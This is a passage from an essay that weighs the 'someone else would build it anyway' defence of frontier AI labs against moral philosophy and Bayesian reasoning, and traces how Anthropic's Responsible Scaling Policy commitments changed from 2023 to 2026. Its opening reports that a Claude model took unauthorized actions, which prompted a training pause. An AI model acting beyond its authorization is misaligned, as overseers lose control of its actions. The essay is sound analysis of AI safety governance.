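He did not say how long the pause would have to last or how much the company would have to sacrifice. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks that summer and had resumed most of it by September. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz described Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions as "substantial pausing" that fell well short of a full pause. His April wording doesn't make clear whether several weeks would be enough. He could sharpen it by borrowing the market's minimum length and named judges, and by specifying the sacrifice. He might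 say, for example, that he would concede if Anthropic went three months without training anything more capable than its best existing model while a competitor released a better one.

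## The case that "someone else would" is no excuse even when true

Suppose Anthropic is right that if it stopped, its rivals would build the same systems with weaker safeguards. Many people would still think it wrong to build something that might kill everyone. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, mostly using examples about weapons. Bernard Williams rejected it in one well-known case, Jonathan Glover accepted it with reservations, and Derek Parfit changed his mind about it.

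### George and the keener chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams imagines George, a chemist who can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist says that the work will continue even if George refuses, and that the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

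Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, so they would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would come more slowly. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams concludes that this answer is wrong. He knows that utilitarians can weigh George's distress against the benefits, but he objects that they let other people's plans decide what George should do with his life. George would have to spend his days on work he abhors because a keener chemist would otherwise do it. Williams thinks a person's actions should come from the convictions he has built his life around, and that it is an attack on George's integrity to ask him to drop those convictions whenever someone else's plans change which act would produce the most happiness.

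Williams did not turn this into a rule. He also imagined Jim, a traveller in South America who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers will free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. But he thought Jim would first have to take seriously the difference between killing someone and acting in a way that leads someone else to kill. He left open why that difference seems to matter less for Jim than for George.

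A safety-focused lab would say it is in Jim's position, since many lives are at stake and refusing leaves them in worse hands. But Jim can see the soldiers and the captives, while the lab has only a forecast. Williams's argument also depends on what the person deciding believes. MacAskill (2013) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that someone with no deep conviction against a job has no reason of integrity to refuse it. A researcher who abhors frontier AI therefore has George's reason to turn Anthropic down, but the argument has little force against those who join because they think the company makes AI safer, and they are the people most likely to work there.

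### Glover's reluctant acceptance

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) examined a scientist in much the same position as Williams's George. He saw that the excuse might also cover hired killers and concentration camp guards, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs, but he could not find a general principle that ruled it out.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job if he refused. If every scientist in that position accepted, the research would go ahead just as it would have anyway. Glover also doubted that a list of absolute prohibitions could work, because the list would be enormous and nobody had explained how to decide what belonged on it. He rejected a principle he took from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn,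 that evil may come into the world but not through me. He thought someone who follows it may be protecting his own moral purity while other people suffer for it.

Glover preferred to count all the effects of taking the job, including the less obvious ones. The scientist who takes it gives up the chance to do something more useful, and he makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. Refusing on principle makes it slightly less respectable and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also stressed what he called spirals, effects that feed on themselves, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. He thought that such effects often defeat the excuse, but said we should accept it when they don't.

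Both sides of the argument about Anthropic appeal to spirals. Amodei's race to the top is an upward spiral, and Liron Shapira describes a downward one when he complains that Anthropic makes building AI acceptable. Glover would count both, but he admitted that people often cannot tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow.

Glover was stricter about people who each do a small part of a larger harm. He imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. He held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. A company that says its own release speeds up the race too little to matter is making the same argument as a bandit who says that taking one bean from each plate does no harm.

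Glover's last conclusion is that people who rightly accept the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it, because others would use it carelessly or selfishly. A company that followed this advice might be acting well, but outsiders trying to check its reasoning could not tell it from a company that had something to hide.

### Parfit's two shooters

Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, describes overdetermined harm as harm that people appear to do together, although no single act appears to do it. In Parfit's example, two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but together they killed him.

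Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. This argument needs a way to decide which acts belong to the set. Petersson (2018) explains in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* that the usual answer is to take the smallest set of acts without which the victim would have been better off. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, it could include the acts of a bystander who had nothing to do with the harm.

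This example is closer to AI than George's, because the keener chemist gets the job only if George refuses it, while Anthropic's rivals are already building. Still, Parfit's principle does not automatically condemn every developer. Suppose three companies build powerful systems. Two are reckless, and either one's system would have caused a catastrophe alone, but the third company's system is safe. The two reckless companies are the smallest set that could have prevented the catastrophe by holding back, so the principle does not condemn the third. It would condemn the careful company if its own system would also have caused the catastrophe, and to settle that we would need to know how dangerous the system was. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, criticised Parfit for assuming an easy, practical way to assign responsibility for single acts when considering only their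 combined effects.

Parfit later withdrew the principle, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "the mistake was mine". He now held that each person should do whatever will have the best expected results given what others are likely to do. A group may then act wrongly even though each member acts rightly. But only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so criticizing the group does not imply that any member should act differently.

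He pictured the choices as a map on which better outcomes are higher ground. The two shooters are in a flat valley, where neither can improve the outcome by changing course alone. In other cases people are on a low peak, where anyone who moves alone makes things worse, though they could reach a higher peak if they all moved together. If Jared Kaplan is right that stopping wouldn't help anyone, Anthropic is in the valley. If a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace, as Anthropic's policy claims, the company is on the low peak. Many of its critics think it is on a slope and could improve matters by stopping.

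On Parfit's later view, a company on the low peak is right to stay there if its rivals' plans are fixed. But if its own pause or lobbying could change those plans, it must take that into account. Parfit therefore ended up close to Glover, and on both views a company has to estimate how others will respond.

### When a replacement really replaces

MacAskill gives a practical version of the consequentialist reply. He imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turns the job down, somebody slightly less able will take it and save nine, so her real contribution is one life a week. MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm. If Sophie works for an oil company and causes no more pollution than her replacement would have, he argues, she makes nobody worse off, and she can give her salary to charity. If she causes less, even the people the company harms are better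 off because she took the job.

MacAskill's best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill says anyone who objects to harmful work because of the harm it does must explain why Schindler deserves admiration. The example is persuasive, but it is an awkward precedent for Anthropic because Schindler helped by running his factories badly, while Anthropic believes it can help only by building some of the most capable models in the world.

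MacAskill does not think that subtracting the harm someone else would have done excuses everything. He accepts Williams's verdict on George for the sake of argument, and he refuses to defend careers such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp. He also accepts that doing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. For example, it doesn't seem right to kill a hundred civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others. A tiny expected improvement is therefore not enough to justify a company's work, unless the company only reduces a danger that people already face. A lab that expected to lower the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 29.9%, while creating new dangers of its own, would need a better reason to build.

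The reply is strongest when somebody else would do the same work with the same results. It is weaker when replacement is only partial, as with Sophie and the nine lives, and it fails when nobody else would do the work. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company will usually be replaced, but the replacement leaves another post empty, which somebody else then fills. Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) argued that such chains make it a mistake to compare a worker only with the person next in line. 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation that had popularised the idea of replaceability, also became more cautious. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advised readers to ask for much more detailed analysis before believing that a job would have little impact because someone else would do it.

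For a company, replacement is harder to judge. When a lab withdraws, its customers, investors and staff may move to its rivals, but no single rival takes its place. In the online debate about Anthropic, one commenter guessed that powerful AI would be delayed by five to ten years if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, because nobody else was pursuing it as effectively. Another said that breakthroughs often come from a handful of people working on an idea that was unpopular until it succeeded. If they are right, replacement is far from complete, at least when several leading companies stop. But both offered only judgements, and we can infer little from a case where all three stop about what would happen if only one did.

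### Would it be like killing Bob?

In the same debate, one critic of Anthropic compared building frontier AI to murder. Even if several people are planning to kill Bob, the critic said, you may not try to kill him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed. A defender replied that a murder victim would normally live if you left him alone, whereas humanity might still die if Anthropic left AI alone, because many other developers are working on it. He argued that a developer that takes part might lower the total risk. He was defending this kind of plan in general, and did not claim to be confident that Anthropic's own conduct was good for the world.

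An example with invented numbers shows what his reply requires. Suppose two people independently try to kill Bob, each with a 30% chance of success. Bob's chance of dying is 51%. If a third person also tries, with a 15% chance, Bob's risk rises to about 58%, even though the newcomer is the least dangerous of the three. It falls to 40.5% only if the newcomer replaces one of the others. The defender's case therefore depends on the careful lab displacing its rivals or making them safer. The critic would forbid the newcomer's attempt even if it lowered Bob's risk.

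The defender thought murder was the wrong comparison, since Anthropic does not mean to kill anyone, and suggested a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic answered that surgeons need the patient's consent. This is a good objection, because nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the risk. It isn't decisive, since doctors may operate on an unconscious patient who would die before he could be asked. But the public can be asked, and a company that relies on the surgeon's excuse should at least want governments to have the power to refuse.

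They also disagreed about why anyone should follow moral rules. The critic favoured firm rules partly because of their consequences. He thought people are bad at predicting the results of their actions, and that firm rules protect them from clever arguments for doing harm. The defender replied that ordinary morality already allows exceptions, including for consent and self-defence. He wanted another exception for people who could lower a risk that others had created, provided they allowed for their own bias and overconfidence. That condition would be hard to meet for a company whose staff stand to become rich if it goes ahead.

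### What each view forbids

A fixed prohibition can forbid a specific act regardless of what others plan to do. The critic's own version, a ban on building a "doomsday machine", is too vague for this. Anthropic could accept it and carry on as before, because it doesn't believe it is building one. A rule against training any model with more than a stated amount of computing power would be precise enough, because inspectors could check whether a company had broken it without forecasting what its rivals would do. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, as Glover's complaint about lists of prohibitions suggests, and would probably use forecasts to do so. But the company could not use a new forecast to justify exceeding the limit each time it wanted to.

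If only outcomes matter, building is wrong only when it is forecast to make things worse. The defender gave one such case, saying he would call a developer highly reckless if it were the only one that could cause extinction and it could simply stop. But a company with even one capable rival doesn't fit that description, and whether it should build then depends entirely on estimates of the outcomes.

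The eventual outcome also wouldn't show whether a decision had been right. Parfit imagined floodwater threatening ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts and equally likely to be in either. Rescuers can close one of three gates. Each of the first two protects a different shaft, saving all ten miners if they are in it and none if they aren't. The third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third, although they know that one of the other gates would save all ten. Similarly, a reckless company may get lucky and a careful one may not, so outsiders judging a company's decision need to see the forecast it had at the time.

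A fixed prohibition will sometimes forbid an act that would have saved lives. If Jim refuses on principle to shoot, nineteen more people die. The defender gave nuclear weapons as an example, since he supports mutual disarmament but doesn't want countries to disarm alone. Anyone who wants AI companies to obey a rule whatever their rivals do has to accept that the rule may occasionally make the world more dangerous. If companies could set the rule aside whenever they expected a better result without it, it would stop them only from doing things they already expected to turn out worse.

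## How a strategy can absorb contrary evidence

A company that justifies its work with a forecast should revise the forecast when it turns out partly wrong, but it is rarely obvious which assumption was at fault. Anthropic's core claim is that a careful company at the frontier makes the outcome safer. Nobody can predict from that claim alone what OpenAI will publish next year or whether Congress will pass a law. To make such predictions, Anthropic has to add auxiliary hypotheses, which are supporting assumptions about things such as how rivals and governments behave. When a prediction fails, the company can blame one of these assumptions and keep the core claim.

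### Neptune and Vulcan

Scientists do this too, often rightly. If a theory and an auxiliary assumption together imply a result, and the result doesn't occur, at least one of them is false, but we can't determine which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem, who was writing about physics, and W. V. Quine, who extended the point to all our beliefs about the world.

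*How to never be wrong*, by the psychologist Gershman (2018), takes its main example from astronomy. Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted, but the prediction also assumed that astronomers knew of every body large enough to disturb the planet. In 1845, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently dropped that assumption and calculated that an unseen planet would explain the irregularities. A year later, observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit precisely without it.

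The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good repairs to a theory from bad ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls a radical revision of Popper's criterion. He thought every theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples", as quoted in LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience overview and transcript*, so scientists can't give up a theory each time a prediction fails. They protect a hard core of central claims and adjust the auxiliary assumptions around it. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, he required such a research programme to make progress both theoretically and empirically. This means the repairs must predict something new, and some of those predictions must come true. Lakatos called a programme that fails this test degenerating.

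The Neptune hypothesis passed on both counts, but the Vulcan hypothesis passed only the first, because astronomers knew what to look for and did not find it. A repair that only protected the theory would have been to claim that something was affecting Uranus that nobody could ever detect in any other way.

This test is better for judging repairs to a strategy than for deciding when to abandon it. According to Mayo's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Lakatos conceded that a defender can protect any hard core "progressively". Someone ingenious enough can always attach a new prediction to the latest repair and, if the prediction fails, make another repair.

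### How much blame the core should take

Bayes's rule can be used to work out how much contrary evidence should count against each of a strategy's claims. You list the possible combinations of true and false claims, and after each observation you shift your belief towards the combinations that made it more likely.

Suppose someone thinks Anthropic's core claim is 70% likely to be true and the auxiliary claim that rivals copy good practice is 50% likely, and treats the two as independent. Together, the claims lead her to predict that rivals will adopt the company's new safeguard within a year, but the rivals don't. She had put the chance of this failure at 5% if both claims were true, and at 80% if rivals don't copy good practice, whether or not the core claim was true. If rivals do copy but the core claim is false, she had put it at 50%, since the company might have produced little worth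 copying. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

| Which claims are true | Belief before | Chance of the failure | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Core only | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.569 |
| Auxiliary only | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.152 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.244 |

She gets the last column by multiplying the two before it and dividing by the total, 0.4925, so that her beliefs again add up to one. Her confidence in the core falls to about 0.60 and in the auxiliary to about 0.19. She is right to put most of the blame on the auxiliary, but the evidence also counts against the core.

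If the same thing happens twice more, each time with a new auxiliary that she had thought 50% likely, the core falls to about 0.50 and then to about 0.39. After three failures, she has gone from thinking the core more likely true than false to thinking the opposite, even though she had a reasonable auxiliary to blame each time. Someone who remained certain of the core would have to raise their probability that all three auxiliaries were false from 12.5% to about 83%.

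How much contrary evidence weakens the core depends largely on whether the alternatives to it would have predicted that evidence. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, examined another difficulty for Newton's theory. After Adams corrected an earlier astronomer's mathematical error, the theory could not account for the moon's gradual speeding up. The auxiliary was that disturbances such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling gave the theory an initial probability of 0.90 and the auxiliary 0.60. He guessed that only about 2% of the alternatives to Newton, weighted by plausibility, would have predicted such an effect. On those figures, the theory's probability falls only to about 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls to about 0.003. If every alternative had predicted the effect, the theory's probability would have fallen to about 0.78.

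Dorling thought that social scientists can seldom protect a theory in this way, because a plausible rival theory has usually predicted the contrary result. Marx expected workers' living standards to fall under capitalism, while most competing theories implied they would rise. Anthropic's situation is closer to Marx's than to Newton's on at least some points. For example, Oliver Habryka had told Anthropic's employees that the company would rewrite its requirement to withstand state-backed hackers before having to meet it.

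The core also suffers more when people were confident of the auxiliary beforehand. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for the simplest case, in which the failure is impossible if both claims are true and certain otherwise. If *c* is the prior probability of the core and *a* that of the auxiliary, and the two are independent, the core's new probability is

*c*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ac*).

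If confidence is 0.70 in the core claim (*c*) and 0.50 in the auxiliary (*a*), a failure lowers confidence in the core to 0.54. If *a* was 0.90, it falls to 0.19. A company that wants to protect its core claim after a failure therefore has a reason to say it never had much confidence in the auxiliary. Outsiders can tell whether that is true only if the company stated its confidence in advance.

Gershman stresses that holding on to a belief after a failed prediction need not be motivated reasoning. Someone who already had strong grounds for the belief should change her mind only a little if the prediction also relied on an auxiliary assumption that could easily be false. In his account, "ad hoc" is just a label for a hypothesis that was improbable beforehand but fits the new observation well, which describes both Neptune and Vulcan.

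The obvious objection is that a defender can choose whatever probabilities give the answer he wants. Dorling admitted that his figures were guesses about how nineteenth-century scientists would have bet, but he found that his conclusion held even when he changed them a lot. Hartmann (2024) doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution, and notes that Mayo called it "Dorling's Homework Problem". Hartmann still defends Bayesian methods as useful for analysing scientific reasoning. For judging AI companies, the main use of Bayesian methods is to make a defender state how likely each failure was if the core claim is true and if it is false.

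### The labs' supporting assumptions

The case for a safety-focused lab at the frontier relies on at least five auxiliary assumptions. Each could fail in a way people would recognise, but a defender would have a reply to each failure.

| Auxiliary | What would count against it | How a defender could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would have done it anyway | The lab holds back a model, and no rival produces one as capable within the time the lab predicted | A rival had one but kept it private |
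| Rivals copy good practice | Rivals ignore a new safeguard for a stated period, or adopt it and later drop it | Careless rivals make a careful lab more necessary |
| Regulation will follow | A stated date passes without a law requiring the safeguards the lab named | The politics will change |
| Influence needs a place at the frontier | Outsiders, or labs well behind, change rivals' conduct or the law just as much | Their ideas spread only because a leading lab took them up |
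| Private information supports the decision | A reviewer with full access disagrees, or later disclosures show that the evidence was weak | The reviewer misread it, or the decisive part is still secret |

The reply about careless rivals lets a lab count either result in its favour. If rivals copy its safeguards, the race to the top is working, and if they don't, they are the "someone worse" who makes the lab necessary. This breaks a rule of probability, because if one result would raise your confidence in a claim, the opposite result has to lower it. In the example, confidence in the core fell from 0.70 to 0.60 when rivals failed to adopt the safeguard, and it would have risen to 0.79 if they had adopted it. Careless rivals do make the world more dangerous, but the case for the lab depends on how much it reduces the risk they pose. It reduces that risk less if they ignore its example, unless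 it also takes customers or staff away from them.

The comparison with astronomy also fails in a way that weakens the labs' case. Newton's law could be true whether or not Neptune existed, but the labs' core and auxiliary claims often aren't independent. Rivals copying good practice, for instance, is one of the ways a careful lab is supposed to make the world safer. The example treated the two claims as independent, so if the forecaster learned for certain from another source that rivals don't copy, her probability for the core would return to 0.70, because the failed prediction would then be equally likely whether the core was true or false. Suppose instead that she thinks the core is 80% likely if rivals copy and 60% likely if they don't. Once she learns that they don't, her probability for the core is 0.60, and blaming the auxiliary can't bring it back to 0.70, because the auxiliary was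 part of her reason for believing the core.

The evidence on whether influence requires being at the frontier is mixed. Holden Karnofsky developed the basic idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, so people outside frontier companies could come up with it. But he has also found that lawmakers are much more willing to require practices that AI developers already follow than ones nobody has adopted. This suggests that some developer has to adopt a practice first, though not necessarily a leading developer.

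Claims based on private information are the hardest auxiliary assumptions to test, because a lab can use them to defend any of the others. A lab can say it has confidential reasons to think that a rival is close behind or that a law is coming. Under Anthropic's new policy, outside reviewers would see its Risk Reports with few or no redactions, but Anthropic was still piloting these reviews in February 2026.

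### Anthropic's review of its own predictions

Anthropic reported on several of these auxiliaries when it rewrote its RSP that month. Its announcement described four ways in which the 2023 policy was meant to reduce risk:

1. The policy would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of training and launching new models.
2. Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might in time become industry standards or shape the law.
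3. When a model reached a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.
4. By the time models reached the highest thresholds, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone.

Anthropic judged that the first two had largely worked. To meet its own standard, it had built better classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Like Zvi Mowshowitz, it credited the policy with encouraging rivals' safety frameworks and the laws in California and New York. It added that some companies had installed their own classifiers and that the European Union had also begun to require safety frameworks.

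The third had mostly failed, although Anthropic saw "some of this effect". Its models were in Karnofsky's grey zone, where test results were too unclear to persuade others. The fourth had not happened. Governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness, and Anthropic concluded that their help would not come "organically" as AI became more capable.

The company then changed its own commitments. It introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals, and separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

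Anthropic did not change its core claim. In the announcement, it does not discuss whether the two failures weaken the case for building frontier models, let alone whether they are a reason to stop. It also still assumes that regulation will follow, since it remains convinced that effective government engagement on safety is "both necessary and achievable". It now calls this a long-term project and gives no date, which makes the assumption harder to refute.

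### Learning or protection

There is a good case that this was honest learning. Companies rarely publish their own failed predictions, and Anthropic had independent grounds for blaming the assumptions it did. The laboratory trial it had supported on biological weapons was still inconclusive, and the US government had plainly lost interest in regulating AI. The company also kept the part of the policy that had worked, the pressure of a public goal, and dropped requirements it thought it could not meet alone. It was reviewing a policy on safeguards, and a company can sensibly do that without reconsidering whether the company should exist.

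On a less generous reading, Anthropic protected its core claim by weakening its own commitments. It rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher safety levels. It presents this as foresight, but it also meant that the company never had to act on its old promise to pause. It attributed the failures to immature tests and an unfavourable political climate, and neither explanation questions its decision to build frontier models. Yet the hope that thresholds would persuade governments was a large part of the case for that decision. If a dangerous result at a leading lab doesn't persuade governments to act, the lab reduces risk less than it expected. If it also can't build the strongest safeguards alone, its future systems are more dangerous than the original plan allowed for. Both findings weaken the case for building, though they may not overturn it.

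The successes need the same scrutiny. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written safety frameworks without Anthropic's example. A company that defends building its models by saying others would have built them anyway should also ask whether others would have done the same good. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether making the models so hard to jailbreak was worth the effort.

Anthropic counts the laws on safety frameworks as a success and the lack of federal action as a failure. Evan Hubinger has all but given up hope that such policies will become law. The prediction that "regulation will follow" is loose enough for both of them to be right. One commenter on Karnofsky's defence said that the laws in California and New York require developers to follow the frameworks they write. If so, a company that removes firm commitments from its framework also reduces its legal obligations, which makes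 the laws Anthropic counts as a success less valuable.

How much the review should change someone's mind depends on how they count successes and failures, and Anthropic's own list of results is compatible with all three of the following counts. With the invented figures from the earlier example, counting two successes and two failures raises confidence in the core from 0.70 to about 0.73. Counting the two failures as one, because unclear test results were part of the reason governments were not persuaded, raises it to about 0.80. Someone who ignores both successes, because they think both would have happened without Anthropic, ends at about 0.50.

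Lakatos would have asked what the repaired strategy predicts. It does make some new predictions about Anthropic's own work. One goal is to develop a method of finding weaknesses in its systems that outdoes the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic could clearly fail to do that. Another goal is to launch "moonshot" projects on information security, which it can achieve just by starting them. In the announcement, Anthropic says only one thing about everyone else, which is that it is hopeful that publishing the gaps in its safeguards could raise public awareness and so lead to better policy. It could instead have predicted that by February 2028 two rivals would publish risk reports checked by outside reviewers and one government would require such reports. It could also have said how far it would lower its estimate of its own influence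 if that prediction failed.

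## What AI companies have said in advance they would not do

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) took the position that a company may reserve the right to go ahead because of its rivals if it publishes the conditions beforehand and admits when it relies on them. Outsiders can then hold the company to those conditions. On this view, the replaceability argument can justify a declared exception but is not acceptable as a standing excuse. METR, then called ARC Evals, issued the document as a template for company policies a week after Anthropic's first RSP. METR had advised Anthropic on that policy and hoped other developers would write their own.

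METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could, so it suggested an escape clause. A company could in some cases keep making its models more capable if it believed the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause, that its scaling was no longer safe, and that the danger was immediate and came partly from its own systems. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

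METR's template allowed companies to use the replaceability argument, but only if they were willing to write a letter calling their own product a catastrophic risk. Few chief executives would want to write that letter, because it would alarm investors and might bring in a regulator. But the template did not list the general public among the people to inform, and it let the company decide for itself whether it had exhausted the alternatives.

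### The emergency exception of 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could build models that it could not yet make safe. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a listed set of tasks testing whether it could operate on its own.

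Anthropic would run its tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. If a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down its weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

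In a footnote, Anthropic said that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would measure a model's danger against a baseline that left out other advanced AI systems. The fact that other language models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". So in 2023 Anthropic used the replaceability argument to explain why the company should exist, but did not accept it as an excuse for a dangerous model.

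Anthropic's policy did allow it to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, in a situation where AI would help to do so. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as it could. A merely careless competitor would not have qualified. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noted that the policy mentioned contact with governments only in this narrow case, and recommended that companies state when they would alert the authorities to risks they had found.

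Anthropic's policy also gave it a way to resume training that did not depend on rivals. If a model triggered a warning, the company could conclude that the test had been too cautious, design a new one, update the policy and resume training. The board had to approve the update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from the shareholders that has a role in choosing the board. Anthropic would probably have needed this exception much sooner than the one involving a rogue state.

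The first policy was precise enough that even a trivial breach could be identified and reported. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed better tracking of its compliance and more flexible rules, and it extended the interval between tests to six months.

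### When a careless rival became enough

The second version, of October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how Anthropic would decide that a model needed them. Instead of running tests it had specified in advance, the company would have to make the case that a model was well short of each threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

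The policy now favored caution when the evidence was unclear, which matters most in Karnofsky's grey zone. This made it stricter in that respect but harder to check, because outsiders could no longer look up which test result would have crossed the threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. It still promised to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

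The second version replaced the exception for a rogue state with a much broader one. In a footnote that remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic said it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", which is the reasoning it had ruled out in the 2023 footnote.

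Every element of the exception had become easier to satisfy. An ordinary competitor could now trigger it, and the danger had to be serious rather than imminent and global. The company no longer had to consult governments first. It only had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. METR would have asked it to exhaust its efforts to get regulation before going ahead.

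Another weakness of the clause was that a forecast could trigger it. Suppose two companies have the same clause, and each expects the other to cross a threshold within weeks with weak protection. Each may then lower its own safeguards, making the other's forecast come true. If both had been required to wait until the other acted, neither would have lowered its safeguards first.

The footnote belonged to the rule on changing the policy, which required Anthropic to publish any change before it took effect, so outsiders would at least have found out. Under the same rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, proposed changes and the board approved them. When no rival was involved, version 2.2 set strict rules for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't provide those safeguards and no temporary measure was good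 enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which kind of protection was missing. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until security was adequate. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to do any of this.

### Delay under version 3

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to hold back unless a rival misbehaved. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic promised to delay only if it had good evidence that rivals were far behind or behaving well. It defended this reversal as a response to a collective action problem.

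Anthropic made two such promises, both limited to models it calls "highly capable". The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

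Appendix A of the policy, which contains these promises, also covers the case where a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost. In that case, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily a delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the replaceability argument is about. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic says that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether the conditions hold. In those cases, it remains free to continue.

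An example with invented numbers shows how easily that could happen. Suppose four competitors are close to building a highly capable model, all four have excellent safeguards, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about any one of them. If those chances are independent, it has only a 41% chance of getting strong evidence about all four. In the other 59% of cases, it has no duty to match them, even though all four have excellent safeguards. Rivals could improve the odds by publishing more about their safeguards, which Anthropic says it hopes they will do.

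Anthropic's promise to wait when it has a significant lead is meaningful because it commits the company in advance in a case where the argument for building fails. A company with a comfortable lead cannot say that someone worse is about to build the same thing. But the lead shrinks while Anthropic waits, and the promise stops applying once the lead is no longer significant. The policy doesn't say how large a lead has to be to count as significant. If Anthropic is six months ahead, regards anything over three months as significant, and loses a month of lead for each month it waits, the promise binds it for three months. After that it may go ahead even if it has made no progress on safety.

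Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new policy as letting Anthropic cross a dangerous threshold first. His reading is therefore right if the race is close, but not if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model. Which situation applies depends largely on what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

### Owning up

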